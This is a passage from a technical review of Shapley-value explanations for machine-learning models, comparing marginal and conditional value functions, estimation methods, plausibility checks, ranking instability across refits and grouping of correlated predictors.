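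This is consistent with the Shapley value's guarantee of zero for a player who contributes nothing, because the guarantee concerns contributions to the value function v, and the conditional v depends on the data as well as on f. In the table above, knowing x2 raises v from 0 to 3.8, so x2 does contribute to v. Sundararajan and Najmi think conditional values could mislead a fairness audit by wrongly suggesting that a lender's model responds to a sensitive predictor the lender has left out of it.

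Janzing and colleagues also offer numerical evidence, but it adds little. For linear models, they compare both kinds of value with a "true" attribution, the coefficient times the predictor's difference from its mean, and find the marginal values closer. That formula is itself the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the comparison favors the marginal values by construction.

### The case for explaining predictions on real cases

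Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead argue that v(S) should be the best guess of the prediction given only the predictors in S. Under squared error, the best guess is the conditional average. By this standard, the marginal version is a poor guess whenever predictors are correlated, even for a linear model. For example, if we know only that x2 = 2, the marginal version gives a guess of 0, but predictions for such cases average 3.8.

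Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that a model is untested on inputs that cannot occur, so its outputs there should not affect the explanation. Models that give the same output for every input that can occur get the same conditional Shapley values, even if their formulas differ.

They use this to answer the unused-predictor objection, again with fairness as the example. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on any change in output when sex alone changes. The new network made the same prediction as the original on 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. Averaged over the data, the marginal value of sex fell to zero, while the conditional values of the two networks stayed similar. The predictions had hardly changed, so any difference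 in how the model treated men and women remained nearly the same. The network had learned to get the same information from other predictors.

Both sides appeal to fairness. The marginal value correctly shows that the second network does not respond to the input for sex, and the conditional value correctly shows that sex still carries information about the network's predictions. But a conditional value above zero cannot show whether a model has reconstructed sex from other predictors or merely uses legitimate predictors that differ between men and women.

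*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) answers the objection by changing the principle so that a predictor must get zero credit only if neither the model nor the density of the data depends on it. In the running example, the density depends on x2, so giving x2 credit does not violate the revised principle. This makes the position consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who wants to explain f alone.

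Two further experiments by Frye and colleagues show what conditional values are good at. In the first, each of 20 predictors was a noisy reading of one hidden 0 or 1, except that in 1% of cases the first five predictors read the opposite value. A model detected these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should rank those five predictors highest. The marginal explanations failed to do so in a quarter of cases when there was very little noise and in two-thirds when there was more, because replacing some values at random itself produced outliers. The conditional explanations failed far less often. The difference is large, but the task suits the conditional approach, because whether a case is an outlier depends on how its predictors fit together.

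In the second experiment, a random forest predicted from ten yes/no answers about other drugs whether a person had used LSD. Frye and colleagues then fitted a separate forest to each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added. The conditional values of the original forest agreed with these gains. Frye and colleagues also prove that as a model approaches the true probabilities, its conditional values come to depend only on how well the predictors predict the outcome. This is useful for learning about drug use, but one learns less and less about the particular model from the explanation.

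### Why marginal explanations can be unstable

The previous section listed four linear models that give similar predictions for real cases. Their attributions at (2, 2) are as follows.

| Model | Marginal φ1 | Marginal φ2 | Conditional φ1 | Conditional φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2x1 | 4 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 2x2 | 0 | 4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 3x1 − x2 | 6 | −2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove this pattern as a theorem in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. For any two models, the mean squared difference between their conditional Shapley values, summed over the predictors, is at most the mean squared difference between their predictions on the data. Models with similar predictions on the data therefore have similar conditional explanations.

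Marginal values have no such guarantee. If hybrids can land where the data have no probability, two models can agree on every possible real case and still have different marginal explanations. In one of their examples, a model outputs 1 inside a rectangle that contains no data and 0 everywhere else. It predicts 0 for every real case, just like a model that always outputs 0, but its marginal attributions are not all zero.

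If the data have some probability everywhere, the theorem needs a condition on a pair of predictors. It concerns the probability that one predictor would fall in a range A and the other in a range B if the two were independent, divided by the actual probability. Roughly, the condition is that this ratio has no upper limit across choices of A and B, even after multiplying it by the combined probability of A and B. Then no constant can bound the change in marginal explanations in terms of the change in predictions. The running example meets the condition because, as t grows, combinations such as (t, −t) become rare much faster in the real data than they would under independence.

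When the two predictors have a correlation of 0.95, the mean squared difference between the predictions of the models x1 + x2 and 2x1 is 0.1. The mean squared difference between their explanations, added over both predictors, is about 0.055 for conditional explanations and 2 for marginal ones. For this pair, the marginal difference is 1/(1 − ρ) times the difference in predictions, where ρ is the correlation, so it is 20 times as large at 0.95 and 100 times as large at 0.99. The theorem's unlimited ratio requires models whose outputs are extreme only where data are very rare. It describes a worst case and does not imply that every refit will substantially change an explanation.

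Still, Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at the lender Discover Financial Services, point out a practical risk: when a company retrains its models periodically, the reasons it gives for a decision may change at the next refit even though the decision does not. A defender of marginal values can correctly reply that 2x1 and 2x2 are different functions and should have different explanations, but this doesn't remove the lender's problem. Miroshnikov and colleagues nevertheless recommend marginal values when the goal is to explain the model.

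### Loans and genes

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither marginal nor conditional values are right in general. They first show the unused-predictor effect on health survey data from 25,535 people. A linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not in the model and had a marginal value of zero, but it received conditional credit, which reduced the credit given to the other predictors. Conditional values therefore depend on which variables the analyst includes in the explanation, even variables the model doesn't use.

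Their example for marginal values is a logistic regression, a linear model for the log odds of an event, fitted to loans from the company LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the predictors by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This is expected, because changing a predictor that the model hardly uses cannot change the output much. The test also suits marginal values by design, because for a linear model they measure exactly the effect of moving one predictor to its mean. It gives little evidence about whether a real applicant could change one predictor without changing others that go with it.

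To test conditional values, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. When several genes are correlated, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, so the model may leave out a gene that affects the response. Ranking genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal value. A biologist looking for genes to test further has little reason to care which of several correlated genes the lasso kept.

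An elastic net is a linear model whose penalty encourages correlated predictors to share the weight. Its marginal values gave a similar result, recovering more of the true genes than the lasso's marginal values. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. So if the aim is to learn about the data, changing the model may work as well as changing the explanation.

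### Estimating the conditional version

The marginal value function needs only the model and some rows of data. The conditional one also needs the distribution of the unknown predictors given the known ones, for every set S of known predictors. With ten predictors, there are 1,022 such sets, excluding the empty and full sets.

The obvious method is to average over rows that match the explained case on the known predictors. With continuous predictors, there are usually no exact matches except the explained case itself. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if that case is in the data, knowing any one predictor leaves only its row, so whichever predictor comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every predictor the same attribution, whatever the model does. A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this.

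Practical methods therefore need some assumption about how nearby cases relate to each other. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compare the main ones:

- The empirical method averages over training rows and gives more weight to those close to the explained case on the known predictors, as measured by Mahalanobis distance.
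- The Gaussian method assumes a multivariate normal distribution, estimates its means and covariances, and draws the unknown values from the resulting conditional distribution.
- The copula method converts each predictor to a normal scale by its rank, draws values as in the Gaussian method, and converts them back. This allows each predictor to have any shape, but still assumes a normal pattern of dependence.
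- The tree method grows a tree that splits the rows on the known predictors, then draws the unknown values from rows in the same leaf as the explained case. It needs a separate tree for every set S.
- The generative method trains one neural network to fill in any missing predictors from the others.
- Regression methods skip the distribution and train a second model to predict f's output from the known predictors alone.

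Olsen and colleagues simulated eight normal predictors with various correlations, so that they could calculate the true conditional values. When predictors were correlated, the Gaussian and copula methods were generally the most accurate, as expected, because the data met their assumptions. When the data's distribution is unknown, Olsen and colleagues recommend the generative method or a regression of similar form to the model being explained. In one experiment, the Gaussian method took about nine seconds of computing time to explain each case, while the best regression method explained all 250 cases in half a second after less than two minutes of training. With only 100 training rows, assuming independence became more competitive, because there was too little data to learn the dependence well.

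Frye and colleagues compared estimates of v(S) by measuring their squared difference from the full prediction across many cases and sets S. This error cannot reach zero because some predictors are unknown, but it is smallest when the estimate equals the true conditional average.

| Data | Marginal | Generative network | Regression network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
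| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

On the drug data, where the ten yes/no answers allow exact matching, the generative network removed about half of the avoidable error and the regression network nearly all of it. The relative gain over the marginal version was largest for the digits and for the abalone data, whose predictors include four weights and three lengths that are tightly correlated. The regression network must be retrained for each model, whereas the generative one can serve any model fitted to the same data. These figures measure errors in v(S), not in the final Shapley values. They are also not evidence against marginal values as a concept, because the marginal version is not meant to estimate a prediction from partial information.

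### Setting inputs, but only within a region

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, look for a middle way. They keep the idea of setting inputs but discard any hybrid that falls outside a region Z where the data are dense enough. If the predictors in S are set without affecting the others, their value function is

v(S) = E[ f(a_S, X_rest) × 1(in Z) ] / P(in Z)

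where 1(in Z) is 1 if the hybrid lies in Z and 0 otherwise, and P(in Z) is the share of hybrids that lie in Z. The region can contain all points above a chosen density, or be the smallest one that holds, say, 99.9% of the data. The analyst needs a classifier that judges whether a point belongs to Z, but no conditional distributions. If two models never differ by more than some amount δ inside Z, their value functions never differ by more than δ, however wildly the models disagree outside it.

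An earlier method, from *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, multiplies the model's output by the density of the data at each point. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product rather than the model. For example, if x1 and x2 are independent standard normal predictors and f = exp(x1²/2), the product depends only on x2, although f depends only on x1.

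They tested their restricted method on the model f = x1, which does not use x2, with a correlation of 0.85 between x1 and x2. Conditional values ranked x2 above x1 in more than 30% of cases, restricted values in 4% and marginal values in none. They then changed the model so that it responded strongly to x2, but only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. With this model, marginal values ranked x2 first in more than half of the cases, and restricted values did so in about 10%.

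Taufiq and colleagues also built a classifier that judged real defendants from Broward County, Florida, by race alone, but used two made-up columns for inputs outside the data. The restricted version ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked a made-up column first. Marginal values ranked a made-up column first more often than race. Conditional values did too, because the researchers had deliberately made those columns correlate with race.

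However, counting which predictor ranks first doesn't show how the credit is divided. In the running example, let Z be the ellipse that contains 97.5% of the data, and take f = 2x1 at (2, 2). When x2 = 2 is known, only values of x1 between about 1.33 and 2.47 keep the hybrid inside Z. Their average is about 1.71, so v is 3.43, and the attributions are about 2.3 for x1 and 1.7 for x2. Extending the region to 99.9% of the data gives 2.6 and 1.4. The restricted version ranks x1 first, but x2, which f doesn't use, still gets between a third and almost half of the credit.

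Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, and one of their results explains it. They prove that an unused predictor gets zero attribution if Z is a box with sides parallel to the axes. A box around a narrow diagonal band would have to include the empty corners, which contain the hybrids that the method is supposed to exclude. The compromise therefore works best when correlations are moderate. At a correlation of 0.95 it behaves much like the conditional version, and the analyst also has to justify the size of Z.

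### Where the dispute stands

Recent work has not settled on one answer. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as having "become standard in Shapley value-based explainability" and leaves the marginal one aside. It uses tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new table without further training. If this proves accurate, estimation would take much less work, but the unused-predictor objection would remain.

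A third position is that both versions lack causal information about the predictors, as the title *cc-Shapley: Measuring Multivariate Feature Importance Needs Causal Context* (2026) suggests. The marginal version uses only the fact that a model's inputs cause its output, and the conditional version uses only correlations. Neither can be used to predict how an applicant's score would change if she paid off a debt, because that depends on how the debt affects her other predictors in the real world.

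A lender's choice can differ between tasks. A letter explaining a refusal should presumably not cite a variable that the model does not contain, which favours the marginal version or Baseline Shapley. A check for hidden reliance on an excluded characteristic needs the conditional version, or at least a direct comparison of predictions between groups. The lender can avoid much of the conflict by attributing to blocks of correlated predictors, since the marginal and conditional values coincide when the blocks are independent.

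## Checking how much an explanation relies on inputs outside the data

Common software returns Baseline or marginal Shapley values, and both rely on hybrid inputs. The harm these hybrids do depends on the model, the explained case and the reference point, so an analyst has to check each explanation separately. She can score the hybrids for plausibility, which requires no new models, or refit the model several times to see whether the explanation changes.

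### Counting the corners that split a group

Baseline Shapley runs the model on every corner of the box between the explained case and the reference point. Suppose that m correlated predictors all have different values at the two points. Each takes its value from one point or the other, which gives 2^m combinations for the group. Only two of them keep the group whole, with all values from the explained case or all from the reference point. The share of corners that split the group is therefore

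1 − 2/2^m = 1 − 2^(1−m)

The share of corners that split a correlated group is half for a pair, three quarters for a triple and 15/16 for a group of five. Adding an unrelated predictor doesn't change this share, because it doubles both the split corners and the whole ones. With several groups, the share of corners that keep every group whole is the product of the groups' individual shares of whole corners, which is why so few corners do so in the credit model of Nair and colleagues.

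A split corner may still be plausible if the two points are close together, so the count only shows where to look. To illustrate the scoring, we add a third predictor, x3, to the running example. It is standard normal and independent of the other two. The explained case is (2, 2, 1) and the reference point is (−1, −1, 0). The squared Mahalanobis distance is now the two-predictor value plus x3², and its 97.5th percentile is 9.3.

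| Corner (x1, x2, x3) | D² | Result | Weight in φ1 | Weight in φ3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, 0) | 1.0 | passes | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | 2.0 | passes | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 4.1 | passes | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 5.1 | passes | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (2, −1, 0) | 90.3 | fails | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| (−1, 2, 0) | 90.3 | fails | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| (2, −1, 1) | 91.3 | fails | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| (−1, 2, 1) | 91.3 | fails | 1/3 | 1/6 |

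Four of the eight corners fail. If x1 and x2 always move together, the calculation uses only the first four rows, and none fails.

The last two columns give each corner's weight in the Shapley formula. Half of the weight in both φ1 and φ2 falls on failing corners, as does a third of the weight in φ3, even though x3 is unrelated to the other predictors. The error in φ3 is usually smaller because its failing corners come in pairs that differ only in x3, such as (2, −1, 1) and (2, −1, 0). If the model makes the same error at both, the subtraction cancels it.

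If every split corner fails, failing corners carry (m − 1)/m of the weight for a predictor in a group of m and (m − 1)/(m + 1) for a predictor outside it, regardless of how many predictors the model has. For a group of five, these shares are 80% and 67%.

With more than about 20 predictors, or with marginal values, there are too many hybrids to list, so the analyst has to sample them. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derives how often each set of known predictors should appear. Every set size from 0 to K − 1 is equally likely, and so are all sets of the same size. In the example, this puts 4/9 of the weight on failing corners, the average of the three predictors' shares. For permutation importance, the hybrids are the shuffled rows, which all count equally.

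### Scoring plausibility

Mahalanobis distance is a poor guide when the data contain curves or clusters. An analyst who suspects either can instead measure the distance from each hybrid to the nearest real row. With 1,000 rows from the two-predictor example, more than 90% of real rows have a neighbour within 0.1, while the row nearest to (2, −1) is about 1.5 away. This distance depends on how the predictors are scaled, and unrelated predictors can hide the effect of splitting a correlated pair. Across 18 independent standard normal predictors, the squared distance between two random rows averages 36, and the split pair would add only about 2. It is therefore better to measure the distance within one correlated group at a time.

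Taufiq and colleagues estimate the density of the data at each hybrid. One method is kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every real row and adds up the bumps. It makes few assumptions about the shape of the data, but its mean squared error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)) for n rows and d predictors. Halving the error takes about 3 times as many rows with two predictors, 11 times with ten and 64 times with twenty. For larger problems, Taufiq and colleagues suggest a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress rows and regenerate them. The autoencoder gives a lower bound on the density, so it tends to reject some plausible inputs.

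An analyst can also train a classifier to tell real rows from hybrids, as Dylan Slack and colleagues proposed in 2020. The analyst generates hybrids the same way the explanation method does, labels them 0 and real rows 1, and fits the classifier to both. Its output for a new input approximates the probability that the input is real. A classifier can learn rules that a distance measure would obscure. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a hybrid bank client who is 20 years old and has 25 years of work experience.

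None of these scores has a natural cutoff. Even (2, −1) has a density above zero in the running example, because a normal distribution covers the whole plane. Taufiq and colleagues set their density cutoff from the scores of held-out rows, which are real rows not used to fit the score. If the cutoff is the 97.5th percentile of held-out distances, about 2.5% of real rows fail by construction, and the analyst can compare that with the share of hybrids that fail. Setting the cutoff from training rows would make it too strict, since each is its own nearest neighbour and a flexible classifier may have memorised them. With only 200 held-out rows, the cutoff depends on the five most extreme, so a larger sample would be better.

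Zhao and colleagues ran the classifier version on hourly bike rental data with 11 predictors and on census records for predicting income. They counted a hybrid as implausible if its score was below 0.3.

| Where the unknown values come from | Implausible hybrids, bike rentals | Implausible hybrids, census |
|---|---|---|
| One reference point | 67% | 76% |
| Whole rows of the data (marginal) | 54% | 45% |
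| Each predictor separately from the data | 76% | 69% |
| Each predictor uniformly over its range | 87% | 90% |

The scores of test rows and training rows had almost the same distribution, so the classifier had not simply memorised its training rows. But the cutoff of 0.3 is arbitrary, and Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier only against the uniform hybrids so that the four shares would be comparable. A classifier trained on such crude artificial rows may miss subtler ones. I would trust the ranking in the table more than the percentages.

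### Testing the reference point

The reference point needs the same test as the hybrids, because every attribution uses it and every hybrid includes some of its values. If its values for a correlated group are implausible in combination, replacing the whole group at once still produces inputs outside the data.

A common choice is the median of each predictor. Like the percentiles discussed earlier, medians give a realistic combination of values when two predictors always rise together, even along a curve, but they may not for other relationships. If x1 is standard normal and x2 is its square, the medians are 0 and about 0.45, but x2 is always 0 when x1 is 0.

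Accounting identities cause the same problem. Suppose three customers have card debts of 0, 5 and 6, loan debts of 10, 0 and 2, and hence total debts of 10, 5 and 8. The medians are 5, 2 and 8, but debts of 5 and 2 add up to 7. Averages would preserve the sum, but they can violate nonlinear relationships between predictors and give a yes/no variable such as homeownership a value of 0.6. The simplest repair is to use the real row closest to the medians.

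A poor reference point may also partly explain why a single reference point did worse than whole rows on both datasets in the table above. The values that a whole row supplies for the unknown predictors are at least consistent with one another. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### What a plausibility score leaves out

A plausibility score does not depend on the model. All four failing corners in the example would be harmless if the model were linear with accurate coefficients. An analyst can therefore look at the model's outputs at the hybrids too, as Borgonovo and colleagues did for the Boston house with a Shapley value of 448. They also plotted the distribution of the linear model's predictions after shuffling one predictor. The distribution had a long tail of extreme prices, which mostly disappeared when the replacement values stayed plausible given the other predictors.

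Extreme outputs are good evidence of a problem, but ordinary outputs do little to rule one out. A random forest's outputs at hybrids look normal even when it is averaging the wrong rows. Borgonovo and colleagues found, partly from plots of this kind, that extrapolation had little effect for their forest, but the plots alone would not have been enough to show this.

If many hybrids fail, the analyst can regroup the predictors or leave those hybrids out. Leaving them out leads to the density-restricted Shapley values of Taufiq and colleagues, which have trade-offs. Even if few fail, another model that predicts equally well might have given a different explanation, and she has to refit to find out.

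### Refitting with new seeds

Training often involves random choices, such as the starting weights of a neural network or the rows used to fit each tree. A number called the seed fixes these choices. The refitting check trains the model several times with different seeds, computes the attributions each time and counts how often two predictors change places in the ranking.

Caraker and colleagues worked mostly with gradient-boosted trees, which add small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. They ranked predictors by their average absolute Shapley value across many rows. They trained 50 models on a dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 predictors. Two measures of cell size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98 and changed places in the ranking in 48% of comparisons. Two other predictors, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance,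 did so in only 2%.

Details of the design matter:

- The rows for computing attributions should stay the same. When each seed came with its own test set, 162 of the 435 pairs of predictors were unstable, compared with 102 when the test set was fixed.
- New seeds may change nothing. Without random sampling of rows or predictors, the software produced 50 identical rankings. Training on different 80% samples of the data brought the instability back, with 45 unstable pairs.
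- The explanation method may add noise of its own. For neural networks, Caraker and colleagues used an approximation of the Shapley value that relies on random sampling. Repeating it on a single network made 11% of pairs unstable, while changing the network made 87% unstable.

They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on the model.

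### Why some rankings cannot be stable

Caraker and colleagues prove that some of this is unavoidable, and they checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They consider three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful if it puts predictor j above predictor k whenever the model gives j the larger attribution.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model in the class.
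- It is complete if it puts every pair in some order, without ties.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two predictors j and k in a correlated group, one model in the class gives j the larger attribution and another gives k the larger one. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, say j, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But a faithful ranking must put k first for the model that favours k, contradicting the stable order.

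The proof is short, and the result applies only if its assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues show that it holds for mirror-image predictors, such as x1 and x2 in the running example, if the training algorithm treats all columns alike. A refit is then equally likely to favour either predictor. However, the argument doesn't require correlation, since two independent predictors with exactly equal effects would also change places from one refit to the next.

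Correlation can make predictors with unequal effects change places too. In one simulation, two predictors whose coefficients differed by 0.2 had a flip rate of 0% at a correlation of 0.5, 19% at 0.8, 48% at 0.9 and 50% at 0.95. In a second simulation, the same difference produced no flips at a correlation of 0.9, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

Conditional Shapley values don't avoid the problem. They change little between models with similar predictions, but in the four-model example even the small change between 2x1 and 2x2 reverses the ranking.

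### A survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common this is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, most of them from a standard benchmark collection. They called a dataset unstable if it had at least one pair of predictors with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value for which more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the pair's order. Of the 77 datasets, 71 had a correlated pair and 52 (68%) were unstable. The unstable share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 predictors and 93% among those with 20 or more.

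They consider 68% a lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate is close to 10%. But false positives are likely too. They calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. A dataset with 20 such pairs would have a 79% chance of at least one false positive if the pairs were independent. This may account for some of the rise with the number of predictors.

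The criterion also counts cases where two predictors that hardly matter swap order, so the survey doesn't support the paper's opening claim that the most important predictor changes in 68% of datasets. It does show that some reordering among correlated predictors is normal.

High correlation doesn't guarantee instability. On 32,581 loans from LendingClub, three pairs of predictors had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, and none was unstable, because one predictor in each pair was clearly more important.

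### Testing a pair and averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose a test for whether the order of two predictors is real. Train M models, let D be the difference between the two attributions in each model, and compute

Z = |average of D| / (standard deviation of D / √M)

If Z is below 1.96, the data don't show which predictor is more important. Five models are suggested for a first look, but with so few the usual critical value would be 2.78 rather than 1.96.

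A single refit can reverse the average order even when Z is high. If D is roughly normal, the chance of a reversal depends on Z/√M, the average of D divided by its standard deviation. A pair with Z = 1.96 has about a 19% chance of reversing in a single model when M is 5, and 35% when M is 25. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a Z of at least 3.7 when M is 5 and 8.2 when M is 25. The analyst should therefore report the flip rate alongside Z.

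Their remedy, which they call DASH, is to average the attributions over many models, typically 25. Averaging reduces the noise in D by a factor of √M, so the average order is wrong less than 5% of the time if

M ≥ 2.71 × (standard deviation of D / average of D)²

With 25 models, this works for pairs whose average difference is at least a third of its standard deviation. In one simulation, the flip rate fell below 1% with 25 models, and in another it fell from 16–19% to 3–4%. For worst perimeter and worst area, it was still 30%, and the formula suggests that this pair needs about 120 models. The paper's table shows a rate of zero at 50 models, but only 50 were trained, so the comparison was probably between the same set of models and itself.

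As M grows, the averages for two truly equal predictors approach each other, and Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting this as a tie. Any finite set of models will still put one predictor slightly ahead by chance, so the analyst has to declare the tie, for example whenever Z falls short of the critical value.

The lender makes decisions with one model, but the averaged attributions describe the models that the lender's training procedure tends to produce. They suit a report on which factors matter in general, but are harder to defend in a letter to an applicant whom one particular model refused.

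### Flips without extrapolation, and extrapolation without flips

Correlation contributes to both problems, but either can occur without the other. Caraker and colleagues also found flips with gain-based importance, which adds up how much each predictor's splits reduce the error during training. This method never runs the model on a hybrid, so there would be no hybrids for a plausibility score to flag.

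The reverse case is the random forest in the earlier example, which gives the irrelevant x2 part of the credit because of its predictions in the corners that contain no data. Refitting a large forest gives almost the same division of credit each time, with x1 always first, so the refitting check does not reveal the problem. Averaging would not help, because averaging 25 forests just produces a larger forest with the same kind of leaves in those corners.

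## Sorting correlated predictors into blocks

If many of the hybrids behind an explanation fall outside the data envelope, the analyst can prevent this by always changing correlated predictors together. She first has to choose a partition, which assigns every predictor to exactly one block. Predictors should share a block if changing them separately would create implausible inputs. Otherwise they should stay in separate blocks, because a block gets a single score and the reader can't see which member produced it.

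Predictors can be sorted into blocks by their meaning, by how strongly they depend on each other in the data, or by how the model combines them. These criteria often lead to different blocks for the same model.

### Grouping by meaning

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) suggests that a model of house prices could have one block for the attributes of the house (type, size, number of rooms, year of construction), one for luxury amenities and one for location. Such blocks have names that a customer or regulator understands, and they don't change when new data arrive. They also suit models with many predictors derived from a few data sources.

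Another reason to group predictors by meaning is that the same information can be coded in different columns. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, consider a lender that counts late payments of under three months (x1) and over three months (x2). It could equally well record the total and the number over three months. Their example model applies the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, to −10 + x1 + 2·x2 + x3, where x3 is an unrelated predictor. The explained case is (0, 40, 20) and the reference point is all zeros. Changing x2 or x3 alone moves the output from almost 0 to almost 1, so Baseline Shapley gives each of them half the credit. With the other coding, changing the total, the number over three months or x3 alone has the same effect, so each gets a third. The late payments' share of the credit rises from a half to two thirds, although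 every prediction is the same. If the two late-payment columns are treated as one block, the block gets a half under either coding.

Subject knowledge also reveals dependencies that pairwise correlations miss. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a method for finding patterns in nucleotide sequences, describes each position with four 0/1 indicators, exactly one of which is 1. If the four nucleotides are equally common, the correlation between any two indicators is only −1/3, but changing one indicator alone produces a position with two nucleotides or none. The method therefore groups the four by rule. Similarly, the total of nine independent debts with equal variance has a correlation of only 1/3 with each debt, even though the nine together determine it exactly.

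But predictors with similar meanings may be almost unrelated statistically. Aas and colleagues worked with 28 predictors that summarise a year of bank transactions. One of them, the standard deviation of the savings balance divided by its mean, was almost independent of all the others, so there is no statistical reason to put it in a "savings" block with the other savings measures. Grouping by meaning can also be abused, since a lender could put a questionable predictor into a block with an innocuous name.

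### Measuring dependence

The alternative is to form the blocks from the data, which requires a measure of how strongly two predictors depend on each other. The usual measure, Pearson's correlation coefficient, captures only straight-line relationships. Spearman's version replaces each value by its rank, so it detects any relationship that consistently rises or falls. Kendall's τ also detects such relationships. It is the share of pairs of rows that the two predictors rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Aas and colleagues prefer Kendall's τ to Pearson's coefficient because Shapley values are not restricted to linear dependence.

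The same threshold can produce different blocks under different correlation measures. For normal data with a Pearson correlation of 0.95, as in the running example, Spearman's coefficient is also about 0.95, but Kendall's τ is only 0.80. A rule that groups predictors with correlations above 0.9 would put x1 and x2 in the same block under Pearson or Spearman, but in separate blocks under Kendall.

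None of the three can detect a relationship that rises and then falls symmetrically, so Miroshnikov and colleagues use the maximal information coefficient (MIC). It divides the scatter plot of two predictors into a grid and calculates the mutual information, which is how much knowing a point's column reduces uncertainty about its row. It then divides the mutual information by the logarithm of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. MIC is the highest value over all grids. It never exceeds 1, and it is 0 only if the predictors are independent.

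Their test case has seven predictors in three independent groups. The first group contains a uniform variable and noisy versions of its square, its sine and half its value. The second is a single variable, and the third contains the two coordinates of points on a noisy circle. With 10,000 rows and the same cutoff for both measures, MIC recovered the three groups. Pearson's correlation joined only the uniform variable and the noisy version of half its value, leaving six groups.

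Because MIC searches for the grid that shows the strongest pattern, it will also find some pattern in noise, particularly if there are few rows. The analyst can estimate the noise level by shuffling one column and recalculating MIC. For multivariate time series, *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) uses another nonlinear measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which compares how similar two rows are on one variable with how similar they are on another. Kim and Park warn that the resulting groups reflect statistical dependence and shouldn't be read as causal.

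### Building the tree and cutting it

The standard next step is hierarchical clustering, as described in *Second-order group knockoffs with applications to GWAS* (2023). The analyst turns each correlation into a dissimilarity, 1 − |correlation|, which is 0 for perfectly correlated predictors and 1 for uncorrelated ones. The absolute value matters because a strong negative correlation makes hybrids just as implausible as a strong positive one. Every predictor starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. The merges form a tree, and cutting it at a chosen dissimilarity gives the blocks.

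Suppose five predictors, A to E, have the following dissimilarities.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 |

A and B merge at 0.10, and C and D at 0.15. After that, the distance between clusters with several members depends on a rule called the linkage. Single linkage takes the smallest dissimilarity between a member of one cluster and a member of the other, complete linkage takes the largest, and average linkage takes the mean.

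| Merge | Single | Average | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C with D | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| {A, B} with {C, D} | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.65 |
| E with the other four | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

A cut at 0.05 leaves five separate predictors. A cut at 0.12 joins only A and B. Any cut between 0.15 and 0.50 gives the blocks {A, B}, {C, D} and {E} under all three linkages. At 0.60, complete linkage still gives these blocks, but single and average linkage merge {A, B} with {C, D}.

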